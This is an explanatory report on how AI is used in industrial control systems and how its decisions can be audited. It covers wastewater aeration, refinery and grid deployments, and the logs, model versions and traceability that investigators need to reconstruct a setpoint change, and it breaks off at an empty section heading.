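# Security and Auditability of AI in Industrial Control and Operational Technology

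## What is an industrial control system, and what does it mean to audit one?

An industrial control system (ICS) is the set of sensors, controllers, networks and operator screens that together run a physical process, such as treating drinking water, generating electricity or assembling cars. It is one kind of operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment. OT also includes building ventilation, fire alarms and the badge readers on office doors. Information technology (IT), by contrast, handles business data. The US standards institute NIST reports in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) that OT is used in all 16 sectors the US government treats as critical infrastructure. Much of this equipment was originally mechanical or analogue, until engineers replaced the older controls with digital ones and later connected those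 to ordinary computer networks.

Such plants add AI on top of existing automation. How much difference the AI makes depends on what the older layers do and how well an outsider can reconstruct their behaviour afterwards.

### The control loop

The basic unit of an ICS is the control loop. A wastewater works offers a simple case. Bacteria in a tank break down the sewage and need oxygen to do it, so blowers push air through the water. Suppose the operators want to hold the dissolved oxygen at 2.0 milligrams per litre. That target is the setpoint. The loop then runs as follows:

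1. A sensor in the tank measures the dissolved oxygen and sends the reading, say 1.6, to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that runs fixed logic in a repeating cycle.
2. The PLC compares the reading with the setpoint and computes an output from the difference.
3. The PLC sends the output to an actuator, a device that acts on the process. Here it is the motor drive that sets the speed of the blower.
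4. The blower speeds up, the oxygen rises, the sensor takes a new reading and the cycle starts again.

In a simple version of the rule in step 2, the blower speed, as a percentage of its maximum, equals 50 + 25 × (setpoint − reading). The PLC sets the speed to 60% when the oxygen reading is 1.6, and to 52.5% when it reaches 1.9. A purely proportional rule like this one tends to leave the oxygen slightly off target, so engineers usually add a term that accumulates past error, and sometimes another that responds to how fast the error is changing. A rule with all three terms is called proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control. Because the accumulating term depends on past errors, anyone who later tries to recompute the controller's output needs more than the setpoint and reading at that moment.

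Engineers can also nest loops, so that the measurement in one loop determines the setpoint of another. For example, an ammonia reading at the outlet of the works might raise or lower the oxygen target in the tank. According to NIST, cycle times range from milliseconds to minutes. NIST also distinguishes three modes of control. In closed-loop control, the result feeds back into the next calculation. In open-loop control, the system follows established settings. In manual mode, people control the system completely.

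### From the tank to the business network

One plant may have hundreds of control loops, and a water company may run many plants. Operators use supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) software to monitor and control equipment spread over many sites. A SCADA server polls the controllers at set intervals (NIST gives 5 seconds and 60 seconds as examples) and can send them new setpoints. A refinery or power station on a single site more often has a distributed control system (DCS), which does a similar job for the controllers of one production process. In both cases, operators view the process and give commands on a screen called the human-machine interface (HMI), and a database called the historian stores time-stamped measurements and events. The company's business network, which sits outside these systems, handles email, accounts and maintenance planning.

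Engineers commonly use the Purdue model to sort this equipment into levels by its distance from the physical process. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* uses the model to show where AI fits. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, from seven countries in all, published it in December 2025. The table below condenses its examples, which include potential uses as well as established ones.

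| Purdue level | Typical equipment | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, actuators | Supplying data to train predictive models or to identify significant deviations |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs, remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing and keeping a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA, DCS, HMIs | Models that detect early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
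| 3: site-wide supervision | Historians, manufacturing execution systems | Predicting maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Corporate IT | Language models and AI agents for business workflows; joint analysis of OT and IT data, including threat detection |

CISA places predictive models mainly at levels 0 to 3 and language models mainly at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. Network design is meant to enforce this separation. NIST advises firewall rules that permit connections only between neighbouring levels, so a machine at level 4 cannot communicate directly with one at level 2 or below. Some plants go further and install a unidirectional gateway, which lets authorised data through in only one direction. A language model on the business side of an outbound gateway can analyse the oxygen readings but cannot send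 anything back through the gateway to the blower.

Products on sale do not always fit the diagram. CISA notes that some OT devices now come with AI built in, and that this AI may need an internet connection to function. Replacing a controller can therefore give a plant AI at level 1, with a link to the vendor that skips every level in between. An auditor has to check both where an AI component sits and what it can reach, because the first does not determine the second.

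### Why safety and availability come first

Plant engineers distinguish safety from security. Safety concerns harm that the process could do to people, property or the environment, for example because a valve has rusted open. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on control and protection systems working correctly, such as a valve closing when the pressure gets too high. Security, or cybersecurity, concerns the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and information systems. The theft of a customer list is a security problem. An intruder who alters a setpoint may cause both a safety problem and a security problem.

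Many plants have a safety instrumented system (SIS) for the most dangerous conditions. It has its own sensors, logic and actuators, and it brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset limit. Designers traditionally kept the SIS physically separate from the ordinary controls, but some newer products combine the two or let them communicate.

An IT department's first concern is the confidentiality and integrity of its data. For OT, NIST ranks human safety first and protection of the process second, and states that "any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable." A screen that locks after three wrong passwords is sensible in an accounts office, but in a control room it could keep an operator from stopping a pump in an emergency.

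Availability also matters because many industrial processes run continuously, and stopping one can spoil the product, damage equipment or cut off a town's water. Staff plan outages days or weeks ahead. Restarting a malfunctioning computer, the usual fix in an office, may not be acceptable.

These priorities explain why plants change their equipment so slowly. NIST puts the typical lifetime of OT components at 10 to 15 years, and sometimes longer, compared with three to five years for IT. Security patches also take longer to install. An office may install a patch overnight, but in a plant the vendor tests it first, the plant's owner tests it again, preferably on a separate system, and installation then waits for a maintenance window. Some systems must be revalidated after the update. Others run operating systems that the vendor no longer patches. Plants may also be unable to choose their own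 security software, because the vendor may stop supporting a system that runs an unapproved third-party program.

Older OT systems are also harder to audit. Many lack error logging and password protection, and their processors may not have spare capacity for either. If a system did not log its errors, nobody can create that record afterwards.

### What an auditor works with

A system is auditable if someone who was not present can establish what it did, on what inputs, under which version and on whose authority. That person may be an accident investigator, a regulator, an insurer or an engineer on the next shift. They might need to find out, for example, why a blower ran at 60% speed at 03:14 on a particular night.

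In a conventional plant, the auditor starts with the logic version, which is the exact program the PLC was running at that moment, together with its settings. Engineers keep it in a project file, usually on an engineering workstation. The historian contains the recorded inputs, in this case the oxygen reading. Logs from the HMI or SCADA system contain the operator commands, including setpoint changes and switches to manual mode. Alarm and event logs show what else was happening at the time, such as a sensor fault at 03:02 that an operator acknowledged at 03:05. Change approvals cover a longer period and show who proposed the current program, who reviewed it and when it went into service.

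The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and its foreign partners advise operators to build a "definitive record", a continually updated and accurate view of the whole OT system (UK NCSC, 2025). Its sources include design documents, PLC project files, passive network monitoring and the memory of long-serving staff. Operators check each item's date, completeness, accuracy and consistency with the other sources. To keep the record accurate, someone reviews and approves each modification, and version control preserves the sequence as an audit trail. The guidance presents all this as a goal, not a minimum requirement.

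With these materials, the auditor can test whether the controller followed its program. A PLC's logic stays the same until an engineer loads a new program, and conventional control logic always gives the same output for the same inputs and internal state. The auditor can therefore load the old program on a test controller or a simulator, feed in the recorded values and compare the output with the log. With a setpoint of 2.0 and a reading of 1.6, the rule above gives 60%. If the log also shows 60%, the controller did what its program prescribed, and the auditor can point to the line that produced the figure. If the log shows 85%, the cause may be manual mode, an unrecorded program change or a corrupted record, which the auditor can check next.

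To replay the decisions of a controller that accumulates past error, the auditor needs the accumulated value too, or has to start from a moment when it was known, such as a restart. The record may also be too coarse for replay, because a SCADA server that polls once a minute misses most of the readings that a controller with a cycle of a few milliseconds acted on. Even if the replay matches the recorded output perfectly, the action may have been wrong, for example because a fouled sensor reported 1.6 when the true value was 2.4.

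### Gaps in the conventional record

Few plants keep everything that the auditor would want, and any fair comparison with AI has to start from plants as they are.

Undocumented change is a common problem. The UK NCSC warns that operating plants often differ from their original designs, and that where no change process exists, the organisation's experts are likely to be the ones who know what changed. By the time those experts retire, the logic version on file may no longer match the one in the controller. The NCSC recommends passive network monitoring partly because the traffic can reveal undocumented changes.

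Shared accounts make it harder to check whether the person who made a change had the authority to make it. NIST acknowledges that people in OT environments may share credentials, and the need for fast access in an emergency partly explains why. When they do, an auditor can tell from the log only that someone with the control-room password changed a setpoint, and needs a shift roster to narrow down who it was.

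Such weaknesses limited a US search for intruders. CISA and the US Coast Guard (USCG) examined the networks of one unnamed infrastructure operator, at its invitation, and found no signs of intruders. However, they could not carry out every check they had planned, partly because the logs were inadequate (CISA and USCG, 2025). Many workstations shared the same administrator accounts, workstation event logs never reached the central log system, and the operator did not keep logs long enough for a thorough study of past activity. The search is therefore weaker evidence that the networks were free of intruders than a complete one would have been. The case covers only one organisation, but the agencies report that several of the findings match what the Coast Guard has seen in similar work elsewhere.

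Inaccurate clocks can also hinder the investigation of a failure across an entire grid. On 28 April 2025 the power systems of mainland Spain and Portugal shut down completely, in the most severe blackout on the European grid in over 20 years. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission system operators, set up a panel of 49 experts, who worked from 12 May 2025 until they published their final report on 20 March 2026. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* attributes the event to many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and the cascading disconnection of generators, and does not list AI among them. The experts could not fully reconstruct the sequence of events. In passages quoted in WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026), they write that many events happened within a very short time and that some of the data was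 not synchronised accurately enough to put them in order. They also could not identify why some generating units tripped before the blackout, because the owners had no fault recordings to provide.

Conventional control systems can therefore be audited in principle, but in practice they are audited unevenly. A new AI component with complete, time-stamped logs could in some respects leave a better record than the controller underneath it. But it may lack the short, readable rule that made replay so informative in the blower example.

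### Kinds of AI and how much authority they have

The term AI is used loosely in industrial control. CISA's guidance counts even conventional PLC routines and some safety instrumented systems as AI that does not learn, but it focuses on systems that learn from data. Four kinds of AI are relevant here.

Predictive models learn a relationship from past measurements and apply it to new ones. A model trained on years of vibration readings might estimate when a pump bearing will fail. If the model's parameters are frozen and its inputs are stored, an auditor can usually rerun it and get the same estimate. But the estimate depends on thousands or millions of learned parameters, so the auditor can't trace it to a single line of code.

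In reinforcement learning, software learns a strategy for acting. Its designers choose a numerical reward for good results. The software tries actions, often in a simulator, and adjusts its strategy to increase the reward. For the aeration tank, the reward might be higher when the effluent is clean and electricity use is low.

Large language models (LLMs) generate text in response to a written request, and could summarise a night's alarms or draft a maintenance order. Engineers usually build some randomness into them, as CISA points out, so an auditor who repeats last month's question may get a different answer.

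An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to plan steps and software tools to carry them out. An agent with access to the historian and the maintenance system could look up a pump's history, compare it with the manual and book a repair. What an agent can do depends on the tools and permissions people give it.

Official guidance on this subject is new. The *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026), which opened the revision of NIST's OT guide in January 2026, proposes new or expanded guidance on AI and machine learning in OT environments.

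For an audit, the kind of AI often matters less than its authority over the process. Advisory AI recommends an action that a person must carry out or approve, which is known as having a human in the loop. Closed-loop AI changes setpoints or equipment without a person approving each change. Engineers also call an ordinary PLC loop "closed", and it too runs without approvals, but a PLC loop holds the process to a target that somebody gave it, while closed-loop AI may choose the target. Both advisory and closed-loop AI are already used in industry, and the same predictive model can serve in either role.

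CISA similarly distinguishes between passive and active systems. It suggests that plants route passive AI's recommendations through their existing change process. It is more cautious about active AI, because a problem can escalate before the operators notice it, and it advises plants to limit active control that has no human in the loop.

In the aeration tank, an advisory model might recommend lowering the oxygen setpoint from 2.0 to 1.7 to save electricity. If an operator agrees and enters the new value, the log records a command from a person the auditor can question. A closed-loop model writes 1.7 directly to the controller. The PLC treats the new setpoint like any other, so the auditor can still replay every blower speed that followed from it. But the PLC's program doesn't show why the setpoint changed. To check that, the auditor needs the model, its version and the data it received that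 night.

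## Where does AI already advise or act in grids, factories and waterworks?

At many French wastewater works, AI already changes the targets for the air supply without a person approving each change, as the closed-loop model did in the aeration example. Some chemical plants let AI move valves directly. Grid operators mostly use AI to forecast, look things up and check requests, and leave switching and dispatch to people and conventional software. Much of the published evidence comes from companies that sell or run these systems, and outside researchers have thoroughly studied only the French wastewater works.

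### Wastewater aeration

Veolia, a French water and waste company, is installing an aeration controller made by the start-up Purecontrol. *Green AI in Industry* (Abitbol, Aghion and colleagues, 2026) analysed 164 of Veolia's French works from January 2022 to July 2025. By July 2025, 139 of them were under AI management. Veolia and Purecontrol supplied the data, and the European Union funded the research.

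Before installation, a works typically held its dissolved oxygen above a fixed level, which engineers had chosen at commissioning and rarely updated. They chose cautiously, because too little air can breach the discharge limits, while too much mainly wastes electricity. Abitbol and colleagues put this trade-off into a formula. The operator should supply enough air to cover a fraction τ of the loads that might arrive, where

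τ = (ψ − p) / (φ + ψ)

Here ψ is the cost of falling one unit short, φ is the cost of overshooting by one unit, and p is the price of electricity. With made-up values of 9, 1 and 1, τ is 0.8, so the operator should supply enough air for 80% of the possible loads. If the forecast requirement is 100 units and its errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20, covering 80% of cases takes about 117 units. A better forecast that halves the standard deviation reduces this to 108 units. The saving comes from a smaller safety margin, and the risk of a shortfall stays the same as long as the forecast is as accurate as the operator believes.

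To improve the forecast, the Purecontrol system combines weather forecasts with flow rates, manual pollution measurements, and oxygen or redox readings (redox potential shows how oxidising the water is). It also uses electricity tariffs so it can shift aeration to cheaper hours. It then sends setpoints to the plant's existing automation, which still drives the blowers.

Each installation begins with a training phase of two to three months, during which Purecontrol sets the thresholds centrally and calibrates its models. After that, the AI acts under a standing authorisation that the plant's managers can withdraw. Purecontrol's team can also suspend the AI and return the plant to threshold control. A lost connection interrupts AI control, and a long gap in manual sampling can too. Plants under AI control must test for ammonium and nitrate at least every ten days. During an interruption, the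 plant returns to threshold control, run either locally or by Purecontrol.

After installation, the AI was off 42% of the time. Withdrawn authorisation accounted for 46% of those hours, connection failures for 30% and decisions by Purecontrol's team for 24%. Counting the plants with AI installed therefore overstates how much of the process AI controls. Because the AI was off so often, an auditor investigating one night at one of these works would also have to establish who or what was setting the oxygen target.

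With the AI on full time, a plant used on average 5.4% less electricity and spent 8.2% less on it over the first ten weeks. The standard error on the electricity figure is 1.7 percentage points, so the true saving could plausibly be between about 2% and 9%. Including interruptions, installing the AI saved 3.0% of electricity. These percentages are for the whole plant. Aeration uses about half of a plant's electricity, so the percentage saving on aeration alone was roughly twice as large. Effluent quality did not get worse, and compliance with the limits improved slightly, if at all.

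The researchers also checked whether the interruptions had distorted the result. When they excluded the weeks in which people had deliberately kept the AI off for much of the time, the estimated saving at full use was 4.4%. In another test, plants with the AI installed but inactive used 2.8% more electricity than before installation, possibly because staff had become less attentive or lost skill. However, the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for deliberate shutdowns, which suggests that much of it came from conditions at the plant when people turned the AI off.

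The comparison is with old, fixed thresholds, so it doesn't show how much a plant could have saved by retuning its conventional controls. The 20% of plants that had been most energy-efficient before installation saw no significant saving.

Vendors report larger savings from single sites. SUEZ's *Driving Energy Efficiency and Operational Control at Elancourt WWTP* reports a 15% cut in total energy use at one French works, nearly three times the Veolia average. Xylem's *Wastewater treatment plant uses AI to reduce aeration energy use* reports a 30% cut at Cuxhaven in Germany, but only in aeration energy, for which the Veolia figure is roughly 11%. Rockwell Automation describes a plant where an AI application runs on an industrial controller inside the plant network and maintains aeration without needing staff to intervene. It reports up to 31% less airflow and estimated savings of more than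 $100,000 a year. These sites may well have been less efficient to begin with, and vendors are more likely to publish their best results than their average ones.

### Chemical plants and refineries

At a butadiene plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, the AI positions valves to meet a target set by staff, whereas the AI at the Veolia works sets a target for the plant's controllers to reach. The Yokkaichi plant uses a distillation column to separate butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. Rain or a sudden change in air temperature can upset the liquid level in the column. Engineers had tried PID control and advanced process control, which uses a mathematical model of the process to adjust PID setpoints, but neither worked well enough, so operators positioned two valves by hand.

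The automation company Yokogawa trained a reinforcement-learning controller for the job on a simulator built from the plant's design data. Engineers then tested the controller against past operating data, including periods when problems had occurred, and then against live data, and asked whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions (Yokogawa, 2022). The AI was only advisory at this stage, before it became closed-loop. Operators entered its proposed valve positions themselves, according to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, an undated case study that quotes the plant's staff.

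The AI then controlled the two valves for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, while people monitored it and "basically" did not intervene. The plant kept its interlocks and other safety functions, and the companies planned for a malfunction of the AI. Staff could stop the AI at any time and return to normal control, which for these valves meant an experienced operator setting them by hand. The fallback therefore depends on the plant keeping people who can do that. One member of the production team recalls several phone calls from operators asking whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. Staff report that the operators have since become comfortable with it.

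The plant's owner, by then called ENEOS Materials, formally adopted the system in March 2023. Yokogawa (2023) reports that it used 40% less steam than manual control to maintain the column's liquid level, so the plant as a whole saved a smaller share. The AI now runs routinely and keeps the level within 5% of its target.

Yokogawa's accounts differ on what happened to the AI model after a maintenance shutdown during which engineers modified the plant. The 2023 announcement states that the same model could stay in use, while the case study states that a new version, with higher stability, began operating after the shutdown, in April 2022. Both may be true if the new version was a light revision of the old one. But an auditor investigating a bad batch from that spring would need to know exactly which version was running, and the published accounts do not make that clear.

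Closed-loop AI has since moved to larger process units. The Japanese oil company ENEOS and the AI firm Preferred Networks developed a system for ENEOS's Kawasaki refinery that controls a butadiene unit (Preferred Networks, 2023) and a crude oil distillation unit (ENEOS, 2024). In Saudi Arabia, Yokogawa (2025) announced AI control of acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili plant, which uses a liquid called amine to clean natural gas.

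| Process unit | AI control | Scale | Published result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kawasaki, butadiene extraction | Continuous since January 2023 | 363 sensors; 9 valves adjusted in tests | More economical and efficient than manual operation; no figure | Preferred Networks |
| Kawasaki, crude distillation | Continuous since January 2024 | 930 sensors; 13 valves | More stable and efficient than manual operation; no figure | ENEOS |
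| Fadhili, acid gas removal | Announced October 2025 | Several coordinated controllers | 10–15% less amine and steam, about 5% less power; evaluation continuing | Yokogawa |

At Fadhili, Yokogawa trained the controllers on a simulator, introduced them in three phases and connected them to the existing production control system so that its safety functions would still apply. The controllers, which Yokogawa calls "AI agents", use reinforcement learning and have little in common with agents built on language models. The Kawasaki announcements do not cover who can switch the AI off or what takes over when it is off.

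Every result from these process plants comes from the vendor or the company running the plant. The long periods of operation are good evidence that the systems can run a real unit, because a refinery would be unlikely to keep a controller that regularly spoiled its product. The savings are less certain, because none of the companies has published enough data for an outsider to recalculate them, and they are usually measured against manual operation, which varies with the operator's skill.

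### Power grids

Conventional automatic controls have long operated parts of the grid without human intervention. Protection devices trip when they detect a surge in current, and some networks route power around a fault. By contrast, the AI that system operators have described publicly is used mostly in the hours and days before a decision, or to help staff interpret information.

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) has gone furthest in using language models. As reliability coordinator for much of the western US, it receives more than 500 new requests a day to take generators out of service and another 200 for transmission equipment. Staff have to check whether the grid can operate without each item, which takes around 40 hours of analyst time for each day of outages.

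CAISO now uses a set of AI agents for this task in production, according to *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, Khuhro's account of a 2026 conference panel. Khuhro is an executive at OATI, which built the system with CAISO. One agent reviews the next day's requests each night and flags anomalies. Another answers questions about operating procedures and past outages, with citations. A third monitors critical outages as conditions change. The nightly run covers more than 500 requests in under eight minutes. Reviewers see the evidence for each recommendation and keep final authority.

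The eight minutes measures speed, but Khuhro does not report how often the flags are right, how many problems the agents miss or how much of the 40 hours the reviewers now save. When the audience asked about missed events, the panel suggested comparing the AI with classical methods, validating each use separately and keeping people involved as a second line of defence. If the agents failed one night, the reviewers could presumably go back to checking requests themselves, though with less time.

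The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) manages 90% of the state's electric load. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two forecasting tools already in its internal market analysis software. One predicts how much energy the grid's batteries will hold, and the other predicts demand from large consumers that can vary their use. Both update hourly and forecast up to a week ahead. Each averages the output of seven machine-learning models, and a neural network provides an additional forecast for some extreme weather. Staff use the forecasts to analyse problems in the market.

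ERCOT was still developing a tool to trace wrong market prices to faulty input data. Its existing rule-based check is slow, and some errors could go unnoticed for more than six months. ERCOT lists language models that would advise control-room operators in an emergency only as a possible future use. It attributes the slow adoption of AI partly to the difficulty of explaining what the models do. Another practical problem is that much of its data is incomplete, inconsistent or hard to access.

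Security rules also constrain the use of AI on the grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets mandatory standards for the grid, including a group on critical infrastructure protection. ERCOT notes that some definitions in those standards may have to change before operators can properly use cloud computing for protected systems. This limits operators' access to the computing power that large models need. NERC's November 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations is guidance and does not change the standards.

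PJM runs the largest US grid region. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) concludes from the company's own trials that AI has enormous potential but that operators will need time to realise it.

Research bodies are building tools that come closer to the control room. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) has an assistant that answers plain-English questions about grid alarms and, as of this year, suggests basic actions. EPRI (2026) presents it as a public demonstration, and an early version covers a single substation. The design keeps operational data separate from the language model. EPRI claims in its slides that the guardrails "eliminate hallucinations" (invented answers), but the slides include no test results to support this. A second EPRI assistant uses agents to run simulations for grid engineers, who approve the scope of the work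 and review the results.

The US Department of Energy's National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR) is developing similar tools. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) shows an alarm assistant that runs on the utility's own premises. Choi, who leads the work, also lists reasons control rooms have been slow to adopt AI: it gives probabilistic answers about a grid that obeys physical laws, rare emergencies may not appear in its training data, and confidentiality agreements make much of the useful data unavailable. NLR's *Super Intelligence for the Power Grid* (last updated October 2026), whose title uses the federal government's new term for AI, describes agents that prepare and run planning studies. Human experts review the assumptions, validate the outputs and approve the decisions.

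At the conference panel, a researcher from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory said such agents need conventional software to support them. Language models have general knowledge of power systems, but they produce types of data that do not exist and sometimes fail to follow instructions. The laboratory's proposed design therefore has the agent call an established power-flow program, check for overloads and voltage violations, and test its recommendation against possible equipment failures before an operator sees it.

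None of these grid projects authorizes AI to dispatch a power station or open a circuit breaker by itself. EPRI's plan for the future control room also keeps a human in the loop and preserves manual control.

### Why operators want AI

The simplest argument for the Veolia system is that it saves money. At full use, it saved an average of €199 a week per plant, or about €10,000 a year, against a net cost of around €2,800. A plant where the AI is often off would save less, but could still recover the system's cost. The researchers also found that plants with AI coped better with heavy rain and sudden peaks in pollution. In those conditions, a fixed threshold reacts late and then tends to keep the blowers running too long.

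Grid operators are more concerned with variability. Wind and solar output changes with the weather, batteries can switch between charging and discharging, and new data centres add large blocks of demand. ERCOT argues that forecasting methods based on historical data and linear models struggle with these patterns. Operators also have more information to read and less time to act on it, which explains the interest in alarm summaries.

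Experienced staff are becoming scarce in both industries. ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* cites the falling number of skilled operators as a reason for automating its refinery, and the Yokkaichi plant's managers likewise cited retirements. EPRI's representative on the conference panel said that grid operators often have less experience of unfamiliar conditions than their predecessors. AI may ease this shortage, but it creates a need for other specialists. ERCOT has traditionally hired people for their knowledge of power systems, and few of its staff are prepared to build machine-learning tools, which need continual retuning as the grid changes.

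### How widespread is closed-loop AI?

Adoption figures are sparse, and none directly measures closed-loop control. Abitbol and colleagues cite data from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, showing that about 4% of European utility and manufacturing firms used AI to automate workflows and decision-making in 2025. That category is much broader than plant control, so the share of firms with AI in a control loop is probably lower.

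In a 2021 Yokogawa survey of 534 decision-makers at 390 manufacturing companies, 42% expected AI for process optimisation to have a significant impact on industrial autonomy within three years. The figure measures expectations, and Yokogawa sells such systems.

The published cases give a rough minimum for how many sites already use AI to advise or act. By July 2025, Veolia had switched on the Purecontrol system at more than 200 French works, and it aimed for about 500. At its largest works, those built for more than 100,000 people, it uses its own AI systems. In the process industries, the cases above are one distillation column at Yokkaichi, two units at Kawasaki and one at Fadhili. Vendors' case studies add individual sites, such as the one Rockwell describes.

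The true number is likely higher. Yokogawa's claim that the 2023 adoption was a world first relied on a search of public sources, which would miss any plant that had kept its system confidential. Abandoned trials are also hard to find, because companies have little reason to announce them. The public record is therefore a better guide to where closed-loop AI has worked than to how often it fails.

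## Why does a decision become harder to trace as layers of automation are added?

Each layer of automation usually passes down a result without the reasons for it. A PLC, for example, may receive a new oxygen setpoint but not the reasons for the change. To recover those reasons, an investigator has to find a record from every layer above the PLC and show that the records all belong to the same decision. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term "traceability" for the ability to do this.

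### A setpoint change at 03:10

The example used throughout this section is invented. A wastewater works has added AI to the aeration loop described earlier, and the AI runs closed-loop at night. One night, the following happens:

1. Sensors measure the flow, ammonium and dissolved oxygen, and the historian stores the readings.
2. At 03:00, a forecast model combines the readings with a weather forecast. It predicts that 40 kg of ammonium per hour will arrive over the next four hours.
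3. An optimiser, a program that searches for the cheapest permitted setting, estimates how much ammonium each oxygen setpoint would leave in the treated water. The estimates are 3.5 mg per litre for a setpoint of 1.8, 3.8 for 1.7 and 4.2 for 1.6. Its limit is 4.0, so it chooses 1.7.
4. At 03:10, the SCADA server writes 1.7 to the PLC in place of 2.0.
5. The PLC applies its usual rule. The oxygen reading is 1.6, so the blower speed falls from 60% to 52.5%.

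The forecast is wrong. The actual load is 55 kg per hour, and by 06:00 the treated water contains more ammonium than the permit allows. An investigator asks who or what caused the setpoint change.

The command can correctly be attributed to several sources. The SCADA server sent it, using the optimiser's account. The optimiser calculated the value, which was correct given its forecast and limit. The forecast model had underestimated the load. A process engineer had raised the optimiser's limit from 3.5 to 4.0 the week before; under the old limit, the optimiser would have set the value to 1.8. A manager had authorised closed-loop operation at night.

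The relevant answer depends on who is asking. A regulator may want to know who approved the new limit. An engineer wants to know what would have prevented the breach, and can find out by rerunning the optimiser with the true load or with the old limit, but only if somebody kept its inputs and settings. The table lists the records the investigator needs.

| Layer | Its part in the change | Record needed |
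|---|---|---|
| Sensors and historian | Supplied the readings | The values the model actually received, with times, fault flags and calibration dates |
| Forecast model | Predicted 40 kg per hour | Model version, data-preparation code, weather forecast as issued, output and time |
| Optimiser | Chose 1.7 | Forecast received, electricity price, limits, program version, and who approved the limits |
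| SCADA server | Wrote 1.7 to the PLC | Old and new values, time, the optimiser run that sent the request, and proof that closed-loop operation was authorised |
| PLC | Slowed the blower | Logic version, setpoint, oxygen reading, mode, output and any accumulated error |

In a conventional plant, a person makes decisions near the top of this chain. In *ProvICS* (2026), for example, an operator chooses the setpoints for a simulated chemical reactor. At the invented plant, the optimiser does this instead, so the investigator has no operator to ask why a setpoint was chosen.

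*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) sets out a similar minimum record for automated decisions in general, including the data available, the model version, the quantities computed from the data, the thresholds and the outcome. The paper warns that many logs hold enough to replay a decision but too little to judge it. Here, a replay could confirm that a forecast of 40 leads to a setpoint of 1.7, but it would not show whether the works should have relied on that model for an unusual night.

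### Learned models have no readable rule

Replaying the forecast gives 40 again, but unlike replaying the PLC, it doesn't lead to a line of code. No single learned parameter stands for a reason such as "low flow on a weeknight".

The investigator can still test the model by changing one input at a time. This might show that its forecast depends heavily on the ammonium reading and hardly at all on the rain forecast. That helps in finding a faulty sensor, but it describes the model's behaviour only around that night's conditions. CISA lists lack of explainability among the risks of AI in OT because it makes errors harder to diagnose and systems harder to audit, and it expects longer recovery times as a result.

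How engineers divide up the task also affects how much they can check. At the invented works, the forecast and the optimiser are separate programs, so the investigator can compare the predicted load of 40 with the real load of 55 and see where the error entered. A reinforcement-learning controller that goes directly from sensor readings to a valve position may not produce an intermediate number like this. Its designers might get better control from it, but the investigator would have to explain the whole decision as a single step.

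### Retraining changes the version

Suppose the investigation begins six weeks later, after the vendor has retrained the forecast model. Given the same inputs, the retrained model predicts 52 kg per hour. This shows only that the retrained model would have made a different prediction, not that the works' records are wrong.

To repeat the original forecast, the investigator needs the old parameters and the code that prepared the data. If that code used to replace a missing ammonium reading with the last valid one and now uses a daily average, the forecast can change even though the parameters are the same. The investigator also needs any data that came from outside the plant, but a weather service may keep only the observed weather and discard the forecast it issued at 03:00.

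A plant may run the same PLC program for several years before loading a new one. Learned models need more frequent updates because of model drift, the loss of accuracy as the process or its data move away from the training data. A plant could freeze its model to make investigations easier, but the forecasts might get worse. If it retrains every month, it has to store twelve versions a year, each with its own test results and approval.

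Even for the two valves at Yokkaichi, the published accounts leave the version in doubt.

### Language models can answer the same request differently

Keeping the old version of a language model may not be enough. Suppose the works also uses one to read the shift notes and choose the optimiser's safety margin. On the night in question, someone wrote in the notes that a local dairy might discharge its tanks, and the model left the margin unchanged.

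The investigator submits the same note 100 times. The model leaves the margin unchanged in 70 runs and raises it in 30. This is good evidence of how the model tends to behave with such notes, and perhaps a reason to stop using it for the task, but only a record made at the time can establish what the model did at 03:00.

Deliberate randomness is one cause of the variation, but the text supplied with the request can also differ. If the model also received the previous day's notes, the investigator has to supply them in the same order and with the same instructions. An agent that looked up a live pump status at 03:00 would get a different answer today, so even a model with no randomness might take a different action.

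### The lower layer may record only an account

The SCADA log has only one line about the change, showing that the account OPT_SERVICE changed the setpoint from 2.0 to 1.7 at 03:10. The account name identifies a program, but not the optimiser run, the forecast behind it or the engineer who changed the limit. If maintenance staff also use the account for testing, an investigator can't even tell from the log whether the optimiser made the change.

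Matching the entry to the optimiser's own log by time may work when the optimiser runs once an hour. It is less reliable if the optimiser runs every few seconds, the two clocks disagree or the SCADA server delays some commands.

OPC UA, a widely used standard for communication between industrial devices and software, links log entries more directly. OPC Foundation's *4.14 Auditing* describes how a program writes a log entry before it sends a request and includes that entry's identifier in the request. The receiving server stores the identifier in its own log entry, then passes that new entry's identifier to the next server. OPC Foundation's *6.5.2 General audit logs* specifies a text field for the identifier in every service request. The investigator could then go from the PLC's entry to the SCADA server's entry and then to the optimiser's.

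If one server writes no audit entries, its part in the decision is missing from the record, although it can still forward the identifier it received and so keep the entries on either side connected. The OPC Foundation says the entire system can then be considered as not supporting auditing. The standard also doesn't require servers to write audit entries to disk, and it leaves the protection of stored logs to others. Even a complete set of identifiers would lead the investigator only to the optimiser's log entry, which may not contain the reasons for choosing 1.7.

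### The vendor may hold the records

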